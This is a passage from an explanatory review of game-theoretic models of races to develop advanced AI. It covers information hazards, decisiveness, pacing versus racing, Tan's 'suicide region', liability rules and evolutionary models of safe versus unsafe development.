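The information hazard depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. If two teams have public capabilities of 0.600 and 0.599, both know who will win if neither changes its precautions, and a tiny cut in precautions by the weaker team would reverse the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues' peer-reviewed model, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2023, replaces this certainty with the logistic curve described earlier. With decisiveness $m$, a state whose score is higher by $d$ wins with probability $1/(1+e^{-md})$. At $m = 0$, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning. At $m = 6$, a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent. As $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches the 2016 model.

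An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), gives examples of what might determine $m$. If developers can build transformative AI by scaling up known algorithms, a lead in computing power may be highly decisive. If nobody knows which of many research paths will work, a leading team may easily choose the wrong one. The teams' choices depend on how decisive they believe the race to be, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could by itself raise the risk.

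Their first three propositions give the safety levels. The first is the no-information formula given earlier, in which $F(c)$ is the probability that a state's capability, after luck has shifted it, is below $c$. With private information, the second proposition gives

$$s(x) = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\int_{-\infty}^{x}F(c)^e\,dc}{F(x)^e}\right\},$$

where $e$ is again enmity. Without luck, $F(c) = c/\mu$ between 0 and $\mu$, and the formula reduces to $x/(1+e)$, as it should. The third proposition establishes that there is a single equilibrium in pure strategies (those that involve no randomizing) when information is public. It has no simple formula except in the limit without luck, where the leader chooses $\Delta/e$ and the laggard chooses $(1-e)\Delta/e$, or 1 and $1-e$ if the lead is larger than $e$.

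In the 2016 model, two states that know they are equally capable abandon all precautions, because any cut in safety would win the race. If luck also affects who wins, a cut of $\varepsilon$ raises a state's chance of winning by only $m\varepsilon/4$. At safety level $s$ and enmity $e$, winning instead of losing is worth $se$, so the gain is $sem\varepsilon/4$. The loss is $\varepsilon/2$, since the state would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss are equal at $s = 2/(em)$, with $s$ capped at 1. With an enmity of 1, the states choose a safety level of 0.1 if $m = 20$, 0.5 if $m = 4$, and 1 if $m = 2$.

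Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They report that with no information or private information, the risk rises with $m$ unless the risk is zero. With public information, they prove only that the risk is higher in a race without luck than in one that approaches a coin toss. In their simulations, the risk rises sharply at first, then falls slightly once $m$ is above about 20.

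They also find that having no information is always at least as safe as private information, but whether public information is safer than private information depends on how much luck matters. In their main example, with $\mu = 1.44$ and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when $m$ is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. They explain that when capabilities are public, states that are close in strength add precautions quickly as luck becomes more important, but when capabilities are private, weak states still take large risks because they don't know how strong their rivals are. They conclude that openness about capabilities is beneficial when research is uncertain, and that secrecy is safer in the final stages of a race.

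### A problem with the private-information formula

That conclusion depends on the second proposition, which gives an inconsistent result when $\mu$ is very small. The two states are then practically identical, so there is nothing to learn about capabilities and all three cases should give the same safety level. With an enmity of 1 and $m = 4$, the solutions for no information and public information both give 0.5, but the private-information formula gives 0.35.

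The error seems to come from treating luck as part of a state's capability. In the formula, a lucky state behaves like a stronger one and gives up some of its advantage to take extra precautions. But states choose their precautions before they know how lucky they will be. The formula therefore understates the effect of luck and overstates how reckless states with private information are.

The size of the error matters for the comparison. The table uses the values from the main example. The columns for the published private-information formula and for public information use numbers from Emery and colleagues' draft. The draft lists an enmity of 0.2 beside these numbers, but they match the 0.9 used in the figure. The other private-information column is approximate because it comes from solving the best responses numerically from the payoffs.

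| Decisiveness ($m$) | No information | Private, published formula | Private, solved from the payoffs | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 38% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

With the published formula, public information is safer at $m = 4$ and more dangerous at $m = 7$. In the direct solution, it is more dangerous at both values. The last row also shows that the main example is almost exactly at the point where the 2016 formulas give equal risks, so we can't use it to determine which case is safer in a fully decisive race.

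Luck can even have the opposite effect to the published one. With $\mu = 1$ and an enmity of 0.5, the risk without luck is 42 percent with public information and 56 percent with private information. Solving the same race at $m = 7$ gives about 25 percent with public information and 20 percent with private information. A few numerical examples don't establish a general rule, but they cast doubt on the advice to be open about capabilities when progress is uncertain. The no-information formula does not have this problem, and ignorance is still safest in every example.

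### When the loser's precautions matter too

Risk grows when the loser's precautions also count. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the winner's safety level a weight of $\gamma$ and the loser's a weight of $1-\gamma$, with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1. In the 2016 model $\gamma$ is 1. A lower value might describe a race with many risky tests, in which both states could have an accident before either wins.

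For public information they rely on simulations, but their private-information result is easy to check without luck and with an enmity of 1. A state that wins after cutting its safety by $\varepsilon$ now lowers overall safety by only $\gamma\varepsilon$. Repeating the earlier derivation with this smaller loss gives

$$s(x) = \frac{\gamma x}{1+\gamma}.$$

With $\mu = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the winner's average safety level is 0.33, so the risk is 67 percent. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the winner's average falls to 0.22, because each state suffers only part of the harm from its own carelessness. The loser is weaker and takes even fewer precautions, averaging 0.11. Overall safety is the average of the two, about 0.17, so the risk is 83 percent.

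When enmity is below 1, a weak state has some reason to be careful even if it expects to lose, because its precautions make its rival's success more likely. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that moderately capable states can then become the most reckless. This is worse than having the weakest states take the largest risks, because moderately capable states win more often.

In the simulations with public information, high decisiveness and a large influence for the loser reinforce each other, and together they can make the race extremely dangerous even when enmity is fairly low. A government that knows its laboratories are ahead therefore can't ignore a trailing rival's precautions, although it could in the 2016 model.

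### What a team reveals

"Transparency" can mean publishing a test score, a training method or a safety audit, and these have different effects in the models. A test score shows how far ahead a team is. If the lead is large, the rival may stop trying to catch up, so the leader can be more careful, but a small lead gives both teams more reason to cut corners. The value of a rule requiring every laboratory to publish its capabilities would therefore depend on how far apart the laboratories were.

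Publishing a method can also change the lead. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, its rival has 0.3, and enmity is 1. With public capabilities, the leader's safety level is 0.6. If the leader publishes a method that raises only the rival's capability, to 0.7, the lead and the leader's safety level both fall to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology can reduce enmity, but here enmity would have to fall from 1 to 1/3 to restore the original safety level. A method that helped both teams equally would leave the lead and the risk unchanged. In Gan's model, by contrast, immediate publication by every laboratory slows the race.

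Information about a team's safety work can also reveal its capability. In the 2016 model with private information, a team's safety level is a fixed fraction of its capability until it reaches full precautions. If enmity is 1 and someone leaks a safety level of 0.45, the rival can work out that the team's capability is 0.9. Teams that expected an audit to publish their safety levels might choose different ones to mislead their rivals, which the model doesn't cover. Gan distinguishes monitoring how much computing power laboratories use for safety from open research, since monitoring makes no finding public. An inspector could check that use without publishing the laboratory's test scores or methods.

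In a race that continues over time, a team may also want to know whether its rival has slowed down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) defines transparency as the speed at which a firm learns that its rival has stopped. With faster news, a firm loses less by stopping first, because its rival can follow sooner, but it also loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first. As a result, when firms only partly trust each other, a modest improvement in transparency can prevent them from stopping early, while a larger improvement would make an early stop possible again.

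## When rivals in a continuing race slow down

In a continuing race, a laboratory that slows down may lead its rivals to do the same. Economists disagree about whether this can end a dangerous race. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms stop racing when the risk of disaster is high enough, but in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan finds that developers keep racing no matter how terrible the disaster would be.

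### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A year at full speed adds one unit to a firm's capability, $A$. The safety threshold is the capability that safety research and institutions are ready for, and it rises by $g$ units a year, where $g$ is between 0 and 1. Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, the hazard rate of a disaster is either constant or grows with that firm's distance above it.

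Since a disaster ends both firms' profits, the expected payoff of firm $i$, whose rival is firm $j$, is

$$V_i = \int_0^\infty e^{-rt-H_t}\; e^{\alpha A_i(t)-\beta A_j(t)}\,dt.$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, $r$ is the discount rate, and $H_t$ is the total hazard up to time $t$, so $e^{-H_t}$ is the chance that no disaster has happened yet. A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate $\beta$. Development costs nothing, so a firm's only reason to slow down is the danger of a disaster.

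Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and one that is ahead picks the best moment to pause and let its rival draw level. Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed $g$. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they race. Either strategy is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by departing from it in any situation, including those that would never arise if both followed it.

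### A constant hazard

The simplest case has a hazard that jumps from zero to a constant $h$ as soon as one firm crosses the threshold. Suppose two firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If they pace together, their profits grow at the rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$ and they face no danger. If they race together, their profits grow at the full rate $\alpha-\beta$, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. For each dollar of current annual profit, pacing and racing are worth

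$$P = \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R = \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+h}.$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

$$h \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

With $g = 0.5$ and $\alpha-\beta = 0.10$ a year, the firms give up 5 percentage points of profit growth a year by pacing. They prefer pacing together to racing together if the hazard is at least 5 percent a year.

The table continues this example with $\alpha = 0.30$, $\beta = 0.20$ and $r = 0.15$. The fourth column gives the payoff of a firm that paces forever while its rival races.

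| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | Paces alone | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | 4.3 | Racing only |
| 8% | 10 | 7.7 | 3.6 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | Pacing only |

At 3 percent, pacing cannot last, because either firm would abandon it to race. Pacing gives each firm 10, while a firm that races gets at least 12.5, even if its rival also goes at full speed.

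At 8 percent, both firms would be better off if both paced, but racing is still an equilibrium. If only one firm slows down, its rival still crosses the threshold at the same time, so the hazard is the same. The firm that slowed down only loses profit, and its payoff falls from 7.7 to 3.6. To reach the better equilibrium, each firm therefore needs to be confident that the other will pace, as in the stag hunt.

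A level firm would lose by slowing down alone even at 20 percent (2.5 against 4). Racing stops being an equilibrium there because of what a firm would do if it got ahead. A leader determines the hazard by itself, so if it slows to the speed of the threshold, the danger disappears until its rival catches up. It loses $(1-g)\alpha$ of profit growth a year and avoids the hazard $h$, so it gains if

$$h > (1-g)\alpha,$$

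which is 15 percent in the example. Above this hazard, a plan to race whatever happens isn't credible, because a firm that found itself in front would slow down.

The two thresholds, 5 and 15 percent, differ by $(1-g)\beta$, which is what a firm gains each year from its rival's slower progress when both slow down. A firm that slows down alone doesn't get this gain. The more a rival's progress hurts, the wider the range of hazards in which firms can be stuck in a race that neither wants. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the range would run only from 5 to 7.5 percent.

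Within this range, even a brief attempt to lead by example can cost a firm money. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the hazard grows with distance, a firm with a small lead paces until its rival catches up and then resumes racing. Its payoff is 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. A profit-maximizing firm that expects its rival to race regardless won't accept even this 1.5 percent loss.

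### Strategies that depend on the past

The three regions describe which of two strategies is an equilibrium. Both strategies depend only on the firms' current positions and the threshold, but firms could also respond to what a rival did earlier. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can then sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either firm ever stops pacing. As long as the hazard never exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$, this threat works exactly when both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, so it does not extend pacing to lower hazards.

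They also prove that low risk makes perpetual racing the only possible outcome, but only if firms are impatient enough that

$$r+h > \frac{\alpha^2+\beta^2}{\alpha-\beta}.$$

In the example above, the right-hand side is 1.3, so the discount rate would have to be over 120 percent a year. For more patient firms, other outcomes remain possible.

When the risk of disaster is high, a firm that stops while its rival goes on still has some protection, because the rival is then in front and has its own reason to be careful: a disaster would end its profits too. Fudenberg and Koh apply this argument repeatedly, working backward from later dates, to find a minimum payoff that every firm can secure. Any equilibrium must give each firm at least that much, which limits how likely disaster can be by a given date. The proof requires a discount rate above $\alpha$ and a safety threshold that advances at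 more than half of full speed.

Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe. When the hazard in the example is 8 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing above the threshold, and both prefer it to pacing. Each tolerates the danger from its rival's turn because its own turn will be so profitable.

### What makes pacing easier

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and a lower discount rate all favor pacing. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the two hazard cutoffs fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent. A hazard of 8 percent, which allowed both equilibria, now rules out the racing strategy. Faster safety progress reduces the extra growth that firms gain by racing, which favors pacing. It also encourages racing by making a race less dangerous, because racing firms take longer to pull away from the threshold,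 but the first effect is at least as strong.

The discount rate doesn't affect the thresholds when the hazard is constant, since the danger begins as soon as the firms cross the safety threshold. It matters when the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the larger dangers later in the race. If the hazard is proportional to distance, a racing equilibrium can exist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

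Safety work can also make pacing harder in this model. Suppose researchers cannot speed up the threshold but make systems above it less dangerous, so the hazard falls from 6 to 4 percent a year. The firms could have paced without any risk at 6 percent, but at 4 percent they race, and the chance of disaster within ten years is 33 percent. This is another case of risk compensation, and it arises only because the improvement lowers the hazard past the 5 percent cutoff.

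The firms can also start too late. Systems already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, while profits stop growing. In the example, at a hazard of 8 percent, level firms pause only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they race forever, even though they would have paced had they started at the threshold. A higher hazard makes them willing to wait longer, up to about 3.9 years at 12 percent.

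### When firms can hide their progress

A firm can respond only to what it sees, and laboratories often use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of $L$ years between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability earns nothing, creates no danger and stays hidden from the rival. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing then gains a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival can react. With $g = 0.5$, a one-year lag allows a lead equal to half a year of full-speed work. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but it cannot close the gap while the cheater keeps racing.

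Firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag when the hazard is low, but they can at every lag when it is at least $(1-g)\alpha$. For hazards in between, they can sustain pacing only up to a maximum lag. Solving the condition for the example gives these maximum lags.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 0.5 years |
| 6% | 1.0 years |
| 8% | 3.1 years |
| 12% | 9.6 years |

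A lag before rivals see a firm's progress matters most when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing, because even a small secret lead is then worth more than continued pacing. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator track their unreleased models. This shortens the lag without requiring faster releases. It does not guarantee pacing, because joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model.

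The assumption that a hidden system is harmless may be the weakest part of this analysis. If an unreleased model could cause a disaster, a firm that cheated would expose itself to the danger sooner, which would discourage cheating. But its rival would face the same danger without knowing about it, and might find out too late for a response to help.

### The suicide region

In finance, a standard argument for caution is that waiting lets an investor learn more before making an irreversible investment that may go wrong. This option to wait is worth more when a mistake would cost more. Tan argues that the option loses its value in a race to deploy AGI because staying out gives no protection, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' race.

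In the model, two developers can each deploy AGI at a cost $I$. It is safe with probability $p$, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the first developer to deploy wins a prize $V$. Otherwise, both developers lose $D$. Tan also lets the other developer have a share of the prize, but expects this share to be close to zero for AGI. Without it, the leader and the follower expect

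$$\text{leader: } pV-(1-p)D-I, \qquad \text{follower: } -(1-p)D.$$

A developer is indifferent between the two roles when these payoffs are equal. The expected loss from disaster, $(1-p)D$, appears on both sides and cancels, so the developer prefers to lead whenever

$$V > \frac{I}{p}.$$

However large $D$ is, it has no effect on this threshold. But deployment gives the leader a positive expected payoff only if

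$$V > \frac{I+(1-p)D}{p}.$$

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. A developer in this range expects to lose by deploying, but deploys anyway because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, and each developer loses 100 in a disaster. The suicide region then covers prize values from 12.5 to 37.5. If the prize is worth 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 20. If each developer would lose 1,000 in a disaster instead, the leader expects to lose 190 and the follower 200. Leading is still better by 10, and the suicide region extends to 262.5.

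Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy refrains too, so holding back is worth about zero instead of $-(1-p)D$. The harm from disaster no longer cancels, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

The race becomes worse if each developer believes it is the more careful one, though they can't both be right. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has an 85 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 percent. Deploying first then seems to reduce the risk of disaster, which is worth another 5 to it when $D$ is 100. It will deploy for any prize above 5.9. If $D$ is 200, it will deploy even if the prize is worthless.

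### Warning shots and liability

Tan doubts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would make developers more cautious, as some people expect. In Tan's account, a warning shot that makes developers fear a larger $D$ does not change the threshold for deployment, and it may even speed up the race if each developer believes itself safer than its rival. Tan thinks a warning shot would help mainly if it led governments to change the payoffs.

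This conclusion is about the size of a disaster, not its probability. The threshold $I/p$ depends on how likely the AI is to be safe, because only a safe AI delivers the prize. If an accident made developers lower their estimate of that likelihood from 80 to 40 percent, the threshold would double from 12.5 to 25. So a warning shot could delay deployment in Tan's model by convincing developers that their methods don't work.

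Tan proposes penalizing the deployer but not the follower, so that the penalty doesn't cancel out of the comparison. If the deployer pays $2D$ whenever its AI proves unsafe, the threshold for deployment rises to the level at which the two developers together no longer expect a loss. In the example, the penalty is 200 and the threshold is 62.5. The penalty has to be twice $D$ because the deployer must take into account both its own loss and its rival's.

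Nobody could collect such a penalty after a disaster that killed everyone, so Tan wants developers to deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. They would then lose the deposit whether or not the AI proved unsafe, and the formula does not reflect this. A guaranteed loss of $2(1-p)D$, or 40 in the example, would have the same effect as a 20 percent chance of losing 200. Developers could not pay even this if $D$ were the cost of global ruin. Tan acknowledges that full collateral is unrealistic and considers liability most useful for disasters that people would survive.

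Close monitoring has mixed effects in Tan's analysis. A developer that can verify its rival is years from deployment has no need to hurry. But if a lagging developer sees that its rival is about to finish, it may deploy an unsafe system to finish first.

### Does holding back lower the risk?

The two papers disagree because they differ on what happens when one developer holds back. In Tan's comparison, the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system, so holding back does not reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down removes the danger for a while, and a rival that follows the pacing strategy also slows down once it catches up.

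Tan's result holds in Fudenberg and Koh's model when two firms are level and one is certain to race. The other firm then faces the hazard $h$ whether it races or paces. Racing is worth $1/(r-\alpha+\beta+h)$ and pacing is worth $1/(r-g\alpha+\beta+h)$, so racing is better however high the hazard is.

We can also add a response to Tan's model. Suppose that if one developer holds back, there is a chance $q$ that its rival does too and nobody deploys, which is worth zero to both. Holding back then costs $(1-q)(1-p)D$ in expectation, and it is the better choice if

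$$q > \frac{pV-I}{(1-p)D}.$$

If the prize is worth 25, a developer should hold back when $q$ is above 50 percent if $D$ is 100, or above 5 percent if $D$ is 1,000. The size of the disaster now matters, and a larger one lowers the $q$ needed to justify holding back. Tan's result is the special case in which $q$ is zero.

Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so the rival's acceleration is the default. A growing prize strengthens the argument. Both developers can foresee that deployment will be worthwhile once the prize reaches 37.5, and whichever expects its rival to deploy then does better by deploying slightly earlier. The rival can foresee this too, so deployment moves earlier and earlier, until the prize is only 12.5. Neither developer can respond to a deployment, because it ends the game. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms develop gradually, so each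 can respond before its rival has gained much.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh obtain both kinds of result by varying how quickly each of two firms learns that the other has stopped. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, every equilibrium has both firms stopping by the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms learn of a stop slowly enough, a firm that stops falls behind its rival while the danger continues, and there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

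Even with perfect information, firms stop late. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. A firm level with its rival increases its profit at a rate of 0.3 through better technology and 0.5 by taking market share, so it keeps going until the hazard reaches 0.8. In the equilibrium they compute, both firms stop at that point, and the chance of disaster along the way is 78 percent. But when both advance together, neither takes market share from the other. If they could agree to stop at the time that was best for both, they would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 22 percent.

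Whether rivals slow down depends on trust as well as news. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that would always prefer to stop if their rival did, but are unsure whether the rival is one that never stops. If they think that is too likely, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

Real laboratories probably fall between these cases. A laboratory with a long lead can delay the danger by slowing down, even if no other laboratory does. A laboratory that is level with several rivals can do much less, although slowing down still reduces the risk somewhat in Gan's scenario, where every laboratory adds to the hazard.

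### Deploying too early or waiting for a rival

Waiting is also worth more if a developer can learn from a rival's deployment, as in Choi and colleagues' two-period model. Each of two firms can deploy its AI in the first period and find out whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second period whether to deploy. A safe system always passes the test, but an unsafe one may pass too. A firm that deploys an unsafe system pays for part of the harm and then withdraws it. If only one firm deploys early and its system is safe, that firm keeps more than half the market after its rival enters.

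The effect of this head start is easiest to see if tests are perfect and the two firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that they are unsafe, a safe system earns 1 per period from the whole market, and an unsafe one costs 5. Two firms that deploy together split both the profit and the cost. If both periods count equally, the payoffs depend on the share of the market that a firm keeps after deploying early alone, as follows.

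| Share kept by early firm | Deploys early alone | Both wait | Both deploy early | Waits while rival deploys | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.32 | Both wait |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 | Both wait or both deploy |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | Both deploy |

The firms always do best if both wait, because testing is free and would reveal everything. At an 80 percent share, each firm deploys early whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. At 70 percent, a firm deploys early only if it expects its rival to, as in the stag hunt. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the "fear of missing out".

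Firms can also be too slow. Suppose that tests reveal nothing, the chance that the systems are unsafe is 25 percent, and an early firm keeps 60 percent of the market. If both firms deployed early, each would expect to gain 0.125. A firm that deploys alone expects to lose 0.05, because it bears the whole cost of finding out whether the systems are safe and later has to share the market. Its rival expects to gain 0.30 by waiting. Each firm therefore waits for the other to deploy, and neither does.

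For a given head start, Choi and colleagues find that competing firms deploy too early when the risk is fairly low and too late when it is higher. When the risk is higher still, nobody deploys in the first period, and competition makes no difference. High risk ends the race in this model because a firm that holds back avoids the loss from a disaster caused by its own system, whereas developers in Tan's model cannot avoid the loss by waiting.

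The two papers also recommend different levels of liability. Tan's penalty is twice what each developer would lose in a disaster. Choi and colleagues find that a single firm should pay less than the total harm, because it receives only part of the total benefit. If society's loss is $D$ and consumers gain $C$ for every dollar of the firm's profit, the firm should pay $D/(1+C)$. For example, if a disaster costs society 20 and consumers gain three times as much as the firm, the firm should pay 5. With two firms, this liability rule corrects only the gap between the industry's interests and society's. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the early firm's advantage and making the firms' technologies less alike, or regulating deployment directly where governments can't do either.

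The model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. A firm can learn from its rival's accident only if the accident is small enough to survive, so the model is of little use for studying the disasters in Tan's or Fudenberg and Koh's models.

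## Evolutionary models, in which developers copy what succeeds

In the continuing races above, each firm works out how its rival will respond before choosing a speed. Evolutionary game theory assumes less foresight. It describes a population of developers that each follow a fixed strategy, race one another, and sometimes copy the strategy of one that has done better. The result is each strategy's long-run frequency, which is the share of time the population spends using it.

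The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts built the model that most of this work extends. They posted it in 2019 as *To regulate or not* and published it in a journal in 2020.

### How a strategy spreads

At each step, a developer A compares its payoff $f_A$ with the payoff $f_B$ of a random other developer, B. The logistic curve from the earlier models gives the probability that it then copies B's strategy:

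$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of imitation. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common value in these papers, A copies a developer that earns 10 more than it does 73 percent of the time, and one that earns 10 less 27 percent of the time. These mistakes matter because they sometimes let a less profitable strategy gain ground.

Very rarely, a developer also tries a strategy at random. The population has time to settle between these experiments, so everyone uses the same strategy nearly all the time. How common each strategy is in the long run therefore depends on how often a strategy tried by one developer spreads to the whole population. In a population of 100 where payoffs don't affect copying, this happens 1 percent of the time.

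### The race between two developers

Developers race in pairs over $W$ steps. A safe developer advances one step per round and pays a safety cost $c$. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances $k$ steps per round, where $k$ is the speed gain. In each round the two divide a market benefit $b$ in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize $B$, which they share if they finish together.

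An unsafe developer suffers a setback with probability $p$ and loses everything it has earned. If it is unsafe only part of the time, its risk is proportionally lower. In each round, someone may also discover the unsafe work, with probability $q$, and the developer then earns nothing in that round.

Each developer in the population follows one of three strategies. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, which means they take precautions in the first round and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

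In most of the calculations, $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and $k = 1.5$. Without detection, these values give the same one-round payoffs as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*: each developer gets 1 if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe, and if only one is unsafe, it gets 2.4 and the safe one gets 0.6. The prize is 10,000, which is worth 100 per step in a race of 100 steps but only 0.01 per step in a race of a million. The market benefits therefore hardly matter in the shorter race and are almost all that matters in the longer one.

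### Three zones in a short race

Han and his co-authors measure success by the average payoff per round. In a short race, two safe developers finish together after $W$ rounds and earn $B/(2W)$ per round each. Two unsafe developers need only $W/k$ rounds, so each earns $kB/(2W)$ per round unless it has a setback. Both are better off safe if

$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p)\frac{kB}{2W}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad p > 1-\frac{1}{k}.$$

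Safety may fail to spread even when this holds. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, which is worth $(1-p)kB/W$ per round to it, and leaves the safe one with almost nothing. To find out which strategy spreads more easily, Han and his co-authors use risk dominance, which means doing better against an even mix of the two strategies. Safety is risk dominant if

$$\frac{B}{2W} + 0 > (1-p)\left(\frac{kB}{W}+\frac{kB}{2W}\right), \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 1-\frac{1}{3k}.$$

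With $k = 1.5$, safety is better for both developers when $p$ is above 0.33, but it spreads only when $p$ is above 0.78. The table gives one developer's payoff per round from the prize alone.

| Setback probability ($p$) | Unsafe against safe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Game | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 120 | 50 | 60 | 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
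| 0.5 | 75 | 50 | 37.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 0.7 | 45 | 50 | 22.5 | 0 | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 15 | 50 | 7.5 | 0 | Stag hunt | Safe |

At $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, unsafe development spreads from one developer to all 100 about 92 percent of the time, while safe development practically never does.

At $p = 0.7$, a lone unsafe developer earns slightly less than its safe rivals. But unsafe developers earn more once they exceed 18 percent of the population, and a short run of mistakes in copying can push them past that threshold. Safe newcomers to an unsafe population would have to reach 82 percent before they earned more. At $p = 0.9$, safe developers need only 18 percent and unsafe ones need 82 percent, so safety spreads.

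Han and his co-authors call values of $p$ below 0.33 the innovation zone, those from 0.33 to 0.78 the dilemma zone, and those above 0.78 the compliance zone. They conclude that regulation is needed only in the dilemma zone. At $p = 0.5$, a rule that makes every developer act safely raises each one's payoff from 37.5 to 50, but at $p = 0.2$ it lowers the payoff from 60 to 50. At $p = 0.9$, developers come to act safely without a rule, although encouragement might speed this up if they are bad at copying what succeeds.

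How long a rule must last also varies within the dilemma zone. At $p = 0.7$, a temporary rule could have a lasting effect, because a lone unsafe developer would do worse than the rest after the rule ended. At $p = 0.5$, the first developer to drop its precautions would gain, so the rule would have to stay in force.

Conditional safety doesn't change the boundaries in a short race, because the unsafe developer gets half a step ahead in the first round and its rival, then moving at the same speed, never catches up. Predicted behavior also changes abruptly at the boundaries. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares language models' play with an evolutionary benchmark that predicts unsafe play 99.2 percent of the time at low risk, 98.0 at medium risk and 1.9 at high risk.

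### Is unsafe development ever better for everyone?

The innovation zone exists because the model counts payoffs per round. At $p = 0.2$, two unsafe developers each expect 4,000 from the prize, while two safe ones each get 5,000. The unsafe pair earns more per round only because it finishes in 67 rounds instead of 100.

Dividing the prize by the number of rounds makes sense if developers can start another equally valuable race as soon as they finish, but less sense for a technology that someone builds only once. If we count the total prize instead, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones whenever there is any risk of a setback. Safety then spreads when $p$ is above two thirds, whatever the speed gain. The innovation zone disappears, and the dilemma zone covers every risk from zero to two thirds.

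Like most of the earlier models, this one counts only developers' payoffs. At $p = 0.2$, each unsafe developer earns 10 more per round than it would if both were safe. If each setback also harmed outsiders by more than 50 on the same scale, the expected harm would exceed this gain.

### Long races

In a long race, conditional safety becomes effective. An unsafe developer earns 2.4 against a conditionally safe one in the first round, but only 2 in each later round, because its rival then stops taking precautions too. Over many rounds, the first-round gain is negligible.

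Without detection, conditional safety spreads against unsafe development once $p$ exceeds $c/b$, or 0.25 with the standard values. But two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones only if $p$ exceeds $2c/b$, or 0.5. Between these values, developers end up more cautious than is good for their profits. Han and his co-authors therefore reverse their advice for this range and recommend encouraging risk-taking.

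Detecting unsafe work lowers both thresholds. If it is detected in half of all rounds, the thresholds fall to 0.17 and 0.33, and even unconditional safety spreads at any level of risk. Han and his co-authors find that more monitoring reduces developers' average payoff when the risk of a setback is low or moderate. When the risk is high, an intermediate amount of monitoring gives the best result.

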